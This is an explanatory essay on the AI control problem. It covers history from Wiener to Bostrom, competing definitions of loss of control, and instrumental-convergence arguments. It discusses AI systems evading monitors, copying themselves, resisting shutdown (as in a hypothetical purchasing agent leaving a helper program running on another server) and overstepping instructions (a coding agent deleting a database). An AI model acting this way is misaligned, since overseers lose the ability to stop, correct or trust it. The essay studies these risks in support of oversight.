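# The AI control problem: what it is and why it concerns businesses and governments

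## What is the AI control problem?

The AI control problem is the question of how people can remain able to direct, correct and stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Mathematicians raised it in the 1950s about machines that nobody had yet built. It is now a practical problem because companies give AI systems long tasks and access to email, money and files.

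Suppose a kitchen equipment wholesaler gives an AI system the goal of reducing the number of orders that arrive late. The system's permissions, meaning the actions the company has authorised, let it read the stock database, write to suppliers and customers, and place orders up to a fixed sum. The operations manager has a stop button on her screen.

The company needs more than the button to remain in charge. The goal has to capture what the company means, because a system told to cut late deliveries could do so by quoting every customer a date three months away. Noticing this in time takes oversight, which means that someone watches what the system does and has the power to step in. The button has to stop everything the system has set going, including scheduled jobs and orders already with suppliers. The manager has to be willing to press it, even after the warehouse has come to depend on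 the system. The system must not work around the button to pursue its goal, for instance by moving its work to another server. After a shutdown, the company will want to change how the system behaves and restart it, which is harder than it sounds because of the way people make these systems.

### Models, agents and training

The core of such a system is an AI model, a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A model's behaviour comes from data and feedback, not from a programmer writing it line by line. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described an early and very small example, machines that learned to play games such as checkers. A programmer gave the machine a list of things to count, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, with a numerical weight for each. From time to time the machine stopped playing, worked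 out which weights best fitted the wins in its past games, and then resumed play with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers machines were clearly better players than their programmers.

Today's language models take the idea much further, with billions of adjustable numbers whose meanings nobody chooses. In training, a computer gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. In later rounds, people or other models grade the model's answers, or a program checks whether it completed a task correctly, and the computer adjusts the numbers to make whatever scored well more likely.

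The trained model contains no line that reads "do not quote a false delivery date". In an ordinary program, a programmer can find the instruction that causes an unwanted behaviour and delete it. A model's behaviour is spread across a very large set of numbers, which researchers can so far only partly interpret. Developers, the companies that train models, change behaviour mostly by training the model again, and then they have to test whether the change holds in new situations and whether any other behaviour changed too. The wholesaler can add written instructions, which the model usually follows, but they don't guarantee what it does the way code does in a calculator. Wiener saw early signs of this in 1960, when he warned that designers and operators would lose an effective understanding of how the machine reached its conclusions.

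An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a code runner, that carries out tasks in many steps with little human involvement. The model reads the situation and chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as its next input. The wholesaler's system is an agent in this sense. *If We Succeed* (Stuart Russell, 2022) uses the word more broadly, as AI researchers often do, to mean anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats and corporations.

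### From Turing's power switch to Good's docile machine

The fear that machines might come to rule people is older than the computer. A timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser under the pen name lukeprog, starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 proposed destroying every machine while there was time. In a 1951 radio talk quoted in Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computing pioneer Alan Turing raised the idea of switching machines off. He said people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought the species would still feel greatly humbled. In a Manchester lecture the same year, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage, but didn't explain how.

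Wiener described a way to lose control of a machine that requires neither malice nor superior intelligence. Machines act faster than people, so an owner may not know until too late when to turn one off. In his example, a bottle factory run for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A working off switch is of little use to someone who lacks the information to decide when to use it. Wiener compared the owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no feedback about their position.

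In its best-known sentence, the paper warns that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better check beforehand that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire". The condition about interference matters as much as the advice, because a badly chosen purpose that would be a nuisance if the owner could step in is a disaster if he cannot. The less the owner can intervene, the more important it is to get the purpose right at the start.

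The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, asked what would happen if machines took over the work of designing machines. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better ones than people can, and those could design better ones again. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). The abstract of his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good's argument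 adds a succession of machines to Wiener's. People would have to keep control of systems that no person had designed, and Good declined to guess what principles those later designs would follow.

By 1970 Good had also thought about Turing's switch. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, suggests paying them well, picks older men who don't fear for their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. The switch works throughout, but the people around it have less and less reason to use it.

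### Bostrom's two agency problems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these worries into a systematic account in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which concerns machines that greatly outperform people in nearly every field. He borrowed his framework from economics, where a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act in its interest. The agent can be a person or a machine. A summary of Bostrom's chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of buying a house. A buyer with no time hires someone to view houses and negotiate. The hired person wants the fee, will never live in the house, and knows things the buyer does not, such as how many houses he actually viewed.

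Bostrom found two problems of this kind in any project to build a superintelligent machine. The first is between the sponsors who pay for the project and the developers who carry it out. It arises mainly during development and is an ordinary management problem, with standard remedies such as background checks on key staff, careful records of every software change, and independent auditors. These cost money and slow the work, and Bostrom expected projects on tight budgets or in a close race to skimp on them.

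The other problem, which Bostrom called the control problem, is between the developers and the machine, and arises mainly once the machine is in operation. He argued that it needs new methods because the usual way of building trust fails. An employer gives a new recruit small tasks first and larger ones after a good record. A machine capable of strategic planning could behave well because it is being tested, so a good record would be much weaker evidence that it can be trusted. He also insisted that a remedy must be in place before the machine becomes superintelligent, since people may not be able to impose one afterwards.

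A business that buys its AI faces a version of both at once. The wholesaler is a deployer, an organisation that uses a system built by someone else. It depends on a developer with its own commercial interests and on a model that the developer only partly understands. A contract can help with its dependence on the developer.

Bostrom sorted the possible remedies into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes which outcomes its behaviour steers towards.

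| Remedy | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Limiting what the system can do** | | |
| Boxing | Cut the system off from machinery and networks, except for a few narrow channels | People guard the channels, and the system may persuade or trick them; a tighter box also makes it less useful |
| Incentives | Arrange rewards and penalties so that cooperation pays | Penalties do not restrain a system that has outgrown everyone else, and people must be able to tell good results from bad |
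| Stunting | Restrict its speed, memory or data | Too much makes it useless, too little leaves it dangerous |
| Tripwires | Monitor it and shut it down at signs of danger | It may evade the monitor, and impatient developers may weaken the system of alarms |
| **Shaping what the system wants** | | |
| Direct specification | Write down the goal or the rules | A small error in the wording or the code can have very large effects |
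| Domesticity | Give it modest goals with little effect on the world | "Little effect" is hard to define |
| Indirect normativity | Have it work out what people would want after long reflection | People must still define that process correctly |
| Augmentation | Start from a mind with acceptable motives, such as a human one, and enhance it | It does not apply to an AI built from scratch, and the motives may not survive the enhancement |

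Bostrom did not expect any one of these to be enough and looked for combinations, such as confining a system that would not leave even if it could. Companies use the same two kinds of measures on today's far weaker systems. The wholesaler's spending cap limits what its agent can do, and the developer's training on feedback is meant to shape what the agent pursues.

Several readers thought Bostrom had made the problem harder than it is. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, collects some of their replies. The science writer Brian Clegg wanted more attention to cutting an AI's power by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called control an engineering problem. He expected people to reprogram an AI that makes bad decisions, and considered engineers unlikely to build one that nobody can alter. The economist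 Robin Hanson thought shared institutions matter more than shared values, as they do between neighbours. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Don't worry about superintelligence* that it is rational to act on the assumption that people will solve the problem, and that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI.

Russell replied to the off-switch argument, "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that." His reply works only against a system capable of such planning. Clegg is surely right about a machine that runs in one building and that nobody relies on. His answer weakens as a system spreads across many sites and a business can no longer run without it. Good's story of the well-paid operators shows that people's reluctance to switch a machine off may be as much of an obstacle as the machine's resistance.

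*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book for general readers by a Berkeley computer scientist, is subtitled "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control". Elsewhere Russell defines the problem as how to ensure that systems of any level of intelligence "remain strictly under human control". He argues in *If We Succeed* that Wiener's warning applies to the whole field, because AI researchers have long built machines to achieve a fixed objective that people supply. People can almost never state their objectives completely outside a board game, so a more competent machine pursues the wrong objective more effectively. This can cause harm even if no machine becomes conscious or evil. Russell proposes building machines that remain unsure what people want.

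### How control differs from its neighbours

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, its users or society intend. The wholesaler's agent is misaligned if it hits its target by quoting dates three months away. The manager has still kept control of it if she sees this the same morning, stops the agent and gets it to behave differently. A system can also be aligned but beyond control, if it does exactly what the company wants but nobody could stop it. The lack of control would become a problem only when the company changed its mind. "AI control" is also the name of a research programme on using models safely even if they are misaligned.

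Ordinary unreliability is different again. The agent might misread an invoice and order 1,000 kettles instead of 100. The mistake serves no goal, and the agent does not resist when someone corrects it. Such mistakes can still be expensive, and if a system makes them faster than anyone can check, its owner has the same problem as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

Misuse occurs when a person tells the system to do something harmful and it obeys. For example, an employee might instruct the agent to send customers' refunds to his own account. Russell argues that misuse would remain a problem even if the control problem were solved, because someone could still remove the safeguards and deploy a harmful design when a provably beneficial one was available. He compares this to malicious software, which nobody has managed to eliminate.

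Computer security deals with intruders. For example, a stranger might hide instructions in a supplier's email, and the agent, reading them as part of its work, leaks the customer list. In that case an outsider has taken control from the company, whereas the control problem itself would remain even if no outsider ever got in. The defences overlap a great deal, though. Narrow permissions and a complete log of the agent's actions help against outsiders, thieving employees and the agent's own misdirected efforts.

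## When would we say that control has been lost?

People use "loss of control" for events as different as an AI agent ignoring an instruction and the extinction of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that without a workable definition officials may raise false alarms over small failures and miss the early signs of a large one. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

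Older industries offer little help because they use "loss of control" to mean different things. In aviation, Stix and colleagues found, it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

### Four working definitions

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation where nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether an extremely costly but successful recovery would count. The 2026 definition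 includes such cases.

The European Union's definition comes from its voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI. The chapter on safety and security, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines the risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", losing one of these abilities is enough. A developer that could still switch a model off, but could no longer change its behaviour by retraining it, would have lost control. The definition includes nothing about whether control can be recovered, though the code elsewhere lists difficulty of reversal as one of several features that can make a risk worse.

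Taken literally, the European definition covers a model that cheats on a test, since its user could not reliably direct it. Stix and colleagues argue against reading it that way. The code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One misbehaving agent in one company hardly does that. This is probably the right reading of the code, but it makes whether control has been lost depend on the size of the damage, which the definition does not mention.

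Somani and colleagues, writing for the policy research institute RAND, define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the consequences need only be potentially catastrophic, the definition includes near misses. An agent that escaped human oversight inside a power company would qualify if it could have caused a disaster, even if the power stayed on.

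Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cast the widest net, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill they introduced in September 2025. It contains seven alternative tests, and meeting any one is enough. An AI system meets them if it:

- acts contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from its operators' rules
- changes its safety constraints without authorisation
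- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

On a literal reading, harm matters only in the last of these, so loss of control would include the wholesaler's agent meeting its target by quoting delivery dates three months away. It would also include a chatbot writing 300 words when its user asked for 200.

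This breadth is less of a problem than it might be, because the bill does not make such behaviour an offence. It would have the Department of Energy test how likely the largest AI systems are to behave in these ways. A long list is reasonable for deciding what to measure, but it would be useless as a trigger for an emergency plan because it would set the plan off constantly.

### What a serious loss would take

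Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to hold for a severe loss of control to happen. An AI system would need capabilities that let it undermine human control. It would also need a propensity, or tendency, to use them that way. And people would have to deploy it in an environment where it had, or could gain, the opportunity to do harm.

The capabilities that could let an AI system escape human control include hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans despite obstacles, persuading people, recognising when it is being tested, and copying itself to other machines. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough and how strong each capability would have to be.

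A system could have all of these abilities and never turn them against the people in charge. It might do so because a person instructs it to, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of human restrictions. The more common worry is that it would do so because it is misaligned.

The relevant features of the environment are how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what permissions it has. The wholesaler's agent deals in kettles, can write to suppliers and customers, and has a spending cap. If the same model ran a cloud-computing company's servers, it would have opportunities that the wholesaler's agent lacks, such as starting new machines and copying itself onto them.

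A business that buys its AI can do little about the model's capabilities or tendencies, but it largely decides the environment the model works in. Stix and colleagues focus on the environment because researchers have not settled which capabilities are dangerous or where the thresholds lie, while an organisation can already list and reduce what its agent is allowed to do.

These conditions describe what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people in charge of it. They distinguish this from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their control weakens without any system resisting. I. J. Good's story of the machine that pays its operators well comes close to passive loss, because the off switch works throughout. Passive loss requires neither deception nor a hostile tendency, so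 a government that tests a model for these before release learns very little about whether passive loss is under way.

Control can also be lost at different speeds. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a split between writers who expect a quick, open takeover and writers who expect small harms and weaknesses to build up until something triggers a loss of control. Active loss can be slow too. A misaligned system could gather money and access over years through steps that each look like ordinary business.

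Barrett and colleagues also report a disagreement about why losing control is bad. Most writers treat it as a hazard, a state that may lead to harm. Others count it as a harm in itself, so in their view people who lived comfortably under a system they could not stop would already have been harmed.

### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues tried to treat loss of control as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. They read 130 works on the future of AI and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 of these scenarios were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost in dollars.

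They place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the event is to interrupt, which means both preventing the AI system from doing further damage and halting the process it has already started. It does not include how hard the damage is to repair. They compare the process to a row of falling dominoes, which has been interrupted if someone stops it halfway, even though the fallen pieces are still down.

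Both axes run from 0 to 100, and the position depends on the logarithm of the cost:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

An event costing $1 scores 0 and one costing $550 trillion, at the extinction end of the scale, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. Stix and colleagues divide the scale into three bands:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. It ends at about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. They do not regard it as loss of control.
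- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it, though perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, including engineered pandemics and attacks on infrastructure.
- **Strict loss of control** is total and permanent. The other four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

The $1.4 billion figure comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, in which officials treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that sum for inflation.

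The bands are useful vocabulary because they let a minister ask whether an adviser means a bad week for one company or a national disaster. The numbers behind them are much weaker. Stix and colleagues had no separate estimates of persistence, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes, which puts every scenario on the diagonal. The graph therefore cannot show a program that nobody can remove from the internet but that does little damage, or a catastrophe that is over in an hour. Stix and colleagues accept that severity and persistence can differ, but think the two are close enough for these 12 scenarios.

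The $1.4 billion threshold is a judgment call, because the least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion and any threshold below that would have divided them the same way. The same government assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues infer from the absence of small scenarios that "loss of control" does not refer to small events. But people who write scenarios have good reason to pick dramatic ones, and 12 is a small sample. Stix and colleagues also left out human disempowerment, the main form of passive loss of control, because it is so uncertain.

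Another problem, which more data would not solve, is that cost measures damage rather than control. If a bank's trading agent lost $2 billion in a minute but stopped as soon as someone told it to, the incident would fall in the band for bounded loss, even though the bank never lost the ability to stop the agent. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that control may also be lost well before any damage appears, and that some small deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

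### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who write about losing control, including Stix and colleagues, seldom define control. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are "not a foregone conclusion". By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whether or not people want it to, and a lottery winner lacks control because she could not win reliably. The paper also distinguishes power over things from getting what one wants, with the example of a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook and so goes hungry.

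Anyone who is in control, whether a person, a company or a country, needs four things on their account.

- **Goal setting.** They must be able to choose goals and also to change them. A company whose board cannot agree on anything fails here, and so does one that can no longer drop an old target.
- **A working control loop.** They must be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over. Norbert Wiener's bottle manufacturer failed at sensing, since he learned about his unsaleable stock six months too late.
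- **Requisite variety.** The term comes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby and means having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A heater that is too small cannot keep an office at 20°C in January, however good its thermostat.
- **Aligned subsystems.** The goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. A parcel company needs drivers who aim to arrive on time. Air Canada had a chatbot that offered customers discounts against company policy.

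Control in this sense always belongs to somebody, at some level of an organisation. If the wholesaler's agent starts reordering stock on its own judgment, the stock manager may have lost control of the shelves while the company still delivers on time and makes a profit. Conversely, every department can meet its targets while the company drifts towards bankruptcy.

Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, which sets their definition apart from the others. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court, for example, the judges lose control of the caseload because they can't check it all, even though no machine has taken over the court. People might also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. The system from the previous section, which does exactly what its owner wants but which nobody could stop, would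 fail only the requirement that people can change their goals.

The drawback of this framework is that it is so broad that a wholesaler whose main supplier burns down has also lost control. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. They also leave it to whoever sets the goal to decide what counts as attainable and reliable. The framework is useful for finding out which part of an arrangement broke, but it would not be enough for an official to decide whether to declare an emergency.

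Barrett and colleagues offer a test that is easier to apply, taken from engineers in safety-critical industries. The people responsible for a system first write down the bounds it must stay within, and they have lost control when the system operates outside those bounds. This can happen even if every component works as designed. For example, two purchasing agents that each stay within their own spending cap may together commit more than the company can pay. But the test misses any danger for which nobody thought to write a bound.

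### Three hard cases

The differences between the definitions are clearest when we apply them to particular cases. In one case, which Stix and colleagues discuss, a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. In another, loosely based on an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, a group of agents leaves its test environment and operates elsewhere for several days before people stop it. The last case is an imagined economy in which every AI system has a working off switch, but firms and governments depend on the systems too heavily to switch them off.

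| Definition | Deleted database | Agents outside their test for days | Switch that nobody can afford to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No, because regaining control was easy | No, unless stopping them was extremely costly | "Extremely costly" fits, but they treat passive loss separately |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Literally yes, but probably too small to be a systemic risk | Literally yes, but it depends on the effect on the EU market | Unclear, because people can shut the systems down in principle |
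| Somani and colleagues | Probably not, because the damage stayed within one company | Yes, if the agents could have caused a catastrophe | Unclear, because oversight may work while nobody can act on it |
| U.S. Senate bill | Yes, because the agent disobeyed | Yes, because the agents went beyond their intended scope | No, if every system does as its operators tell it |
| Stix and colleagues | No, only a deviation | Only a deviation, unless the damage passes about $1.4 billion | Not on the scale |
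| Chin and colleagues | Yes for the data, no for the business if it recovers | Yes for the developer, during those days | Yes for society, if it can no longer change course |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes, if the bounds ruled out deletion | Yes, if staying inside the test was one of the bounds | Only if someone had set a limit on dependence |

The narrow definitions make more sense for the deleted database. The company could stop the agent at once, and its remaining problem was the missing data. If we called this a loss of control, we would have no stronger term for an agent that kept going despite attempts to stop it.

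On the second day that the agents were outside their test, nobody could know whether people would stop them on the fifth day or never. Someone using the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* might have to wait for the outcome before saying whether control was lost. The European wording concerns what people are able to do now, so someone using it could answer on the second day. That makes it the better basis for an emergency plan, while the cost of recovery is the better measure of how serious an incident turned out to be.

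The Senate bill's definition is the broadest in the other two cases, but it does not cover the case where people depend on an AI system too heavily to switch it off, because all seven of its tests concern how the system behaves. Chin and colleagues have the clearest grounds for counting this as a loss of control. But dependence alone cannot be enough. A modern city also depends on electricity too heavily to switch it off, yet few people would say that electricity has taken control of the city, since the power supply does not decide what the city does. If AI systems made the decisions on lending, hiring and public spending, and people could neither change those decisions nor do without the systems, it would be fair to say that control had been lost. Some researchers call a slow slide into that position gradual disempowerment.

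### Is more control always better?

All these definitions treat losing control as something to avoid. Chin and colleagues mention a dissenter, the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argued in 2022 that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom. Self-control is usually good, perhaps even in itself, but controlling another person is usually bad, with slavery the extreme case.

Nyholm applied this to machines. When an AI system works as an extension of its user's own agency, controlling it resembles self-control, and an organisation that fails to control it shows a lack of discipline. Humanlike robots pose a dilemma. Nyholm doubted that robots would become persons, but thought that wanting complete control over something made to look and act like a person represents something wrong. Yet leaving such a robot uncontrolled might be unsafe. He therefore suggested not building humanlike robots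 without a very good reason.

The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied in 2023 that nobody should want complete control over AI, because a system saves its owner no work if the owner has to dictate its every move. People need considerable control, enough to keep the system within limits and to step in when necessary. Vacek also denied that controlling other people is wrong by default. Parents control small children and employers direct their staff, and both would be failing in their roles if they did not. Such control is acceptable as long as it stays within the role, so an employer may check an employee's work but may not interfere with her religion.

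Vacek's first point fits the definitions above, since none of them requires people to dictate each step. Her comparison with employment is incomplete, because an employer may direct or dismiss a worker but may not rewrite the worker's character or switch her off, while the European definition includes the ability to modify a model and shut it down. This difference doesn't matter for the wholesaler's purchasing agent, because there is little reason to think the agent can be wronged. If an AI system had interests of its own, Vacek's argument would justify giving it orders, but retraining it or shutting it down would need a separate defence.

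## Why might a capable AI system resist being corrected or switched off?

An AI system with an ordinary goal might resist correction, even if nobody built it to, because correction would interfere with that goal.

### The instrumental-goal argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with harmless goals can still cause harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

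Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with other goals, as money does for most people. These goals converge if systems with very different final goals all pursue the same few instrumental ones. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no final goal except making paperclips. If he is right, nobody can count on a system developing benevolent goals as it becomes more capable.

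The argument has three premises:

1. The system pursues goals over time, choosing actions for their later effects.
2. Most goals are easier to reach if the system stays in operation, keeps the goal it has and gains resources.
3. A capable system will notice this and act on it.

Suppose the kitchen wholesaler's agent has the goal of reducing late deliveries over the coming year. The manager plans to switch it off on Friday and have it changed so that it weighs costs too. Both steps would lead to more late deliveries, because the agent can't chase suppliers while it is off and will sometimes choose a slower van once it weighs costs. A higher spending limit would help it reduce late deliveries. If the agent can work this out and can influence what happens on Friday, its goal gives it a reason to use that influence.

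A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it is indifferent to its own existence, because it can't deliver the coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example, in co-author Stuart Russell's words "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", to answer some sceptics who have argued that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself.

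### Do trained models pursue goals?

Most technology does its job without wanting anything. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why a very intelligent machine could not also play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without desires, but he grants for the sake of argument that it would have some. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that many versions of the argument also assume that an AI system is a maximiser, which scores every possible outcome, weights each score by its likelihood and picks the action with the best average.

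Training an AI model does not guarantee that it will try to maximise a goal. Training could instead produce a large set of habits that work well together on the training tasks. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is hardly pursuing a goal afterwards.

The argument also applies to systems that are not maximisers, as long as they keep at a task and find ways round obstacles. Companies pay for agents that do this, since a purchasing agent that gave up whenever a supplier failed to reply would be useless. The danger is that the agent also tries to get round its manager's attempt to stop it. The argument is weak for a chatbot, or for an agent that gains nothing from still running next week because its task ends tonight, but it is stronger for an agent with a target for the year.

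### Does staying on serve most goals?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to prove something like the second premise. They studied an idealised machine that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. They asked what optimal policies have in common across many ways of assigning the rewards.

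A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the machine can stay permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and only its long-run average reward counts. Of all the ways to assign ten different rewards to these states, one-tenth give the off state the highest reward. In the rest, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. This happens even though nobody has rewarded survival, because the machine is on in nine of the ten states.

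Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and show that under certain symmetries, states that leave more options open give the machine more power for most assignments of reward. They also apply the result to Pac-Man, keeping its rules of movement but dropping its usual score. A player caught by a ghost can reach only a single "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes, so under most scoring rules it is optimal to avoid immediate capture.

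Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that a superintelligent system would seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies, while trained systems are rarely optimal and seldom have full information about their situation. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also give an example in which gaining power is a detour that most goals do not require.

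The weak point is the word "most", which gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, even though developers don't pick rewards by shuffling. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't show that this person could easily have become one.

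He also proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. By the same counting, most rewards now favour going to Dreamland. In the small example, if we split "off" into 100 slightly different off states, the highest reward falls on one of them in about 92% of shuffles. Either the danger is easy to remove by adding states, or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. I see no good way round this for anyone who wants to use the theorems as a forecast. But the theorems do show that a system could avoid shutdown without anyone giving it a survival instinct, which the sceptics denied.

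Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the theorems apply more closely to trained systems. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the situations the system met in training, so its behaviour in new situations could be almost anything. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this assumption implausible because modern models carry over what they have learned to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across one before.

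Gallow tests the premise differently, by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. These can include desires about how an outcome comes about as well as about the outcome itself. Given any two options with different consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. If it can only accept shutdown or resist it, it is therefore equally likely to do either.

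With three or more options, the agent leans towards those that leave less to chance, those that preserve its desires, and those that give it more choices later. These biases can be mild. In one illustration, the chances of the agent choosing each of three options are 38%, 33% and 29% instead of a third each. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. Survival could even count against an option, because a highly disruptive agent makes the future harder to predict if it stays around.

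This seriously weakens the claim that *almost any* goal leads to self-preservation. It matters less for the systems companies buy, because their goals are not random. Cutting late deliveries, keeping a website running and winning customers are all continuing jobs, and a system does them better when it is on. But companies also want systems that follow instructions, and developers train for that too. If doing the job conflicts with following an instruction, what the system does depends on its training and can't be worked out by counting possible goals.

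Philosophers also disagree about goal preservation. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not protect its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Gallow, by contrast, finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. The timing argument may be right about what rationality requires, but the wholesaler still has reason to worry. If the agent compares possible futures by how many deliveries are late, a future in which it has stopped caring about them will still tend to come out worse.

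### Would the system act on it?

Bostrom infers that if something would be useful to a system, the system is likely to pursue it. Gallow objects that being a billionaire would be useful to many people who never try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

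People's other goals also limit how they pursue money and power. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every rival, partly because they may care a little about the people who live in rival countries. The argument ends in catastrophe only if an AI system wants power so strongly, and cares so little about anything else, that it is willing to permanently disempower humanity.

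Thorstad thinks today's language models understand morality too well to make such mistakes. He told GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible reasons. This is some evidence that models understand what people mean, but weaker evidence of how they will act, since a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently in the middle of a long task.

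These objections are much stronger against the prediction of a takeover than against the prediction of small acts of resistance. Gallow's point about the downsides of resisting also implies that resistance is more likely when those downsides are small, as they sometimes are. The wholesaler's agent could get past Friday's shutdown without disempowering anybody, by scheduling next week's orders in advance or leaving a helper program running on another server. An agent with only a mild preference for finishing its work might do this if nothing in its training discouraged it.

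### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would give a machine a reason not to resist being switched off. They modelled the problem as a game between a human and a robot, in which the robot moves first. The robot can carry out an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

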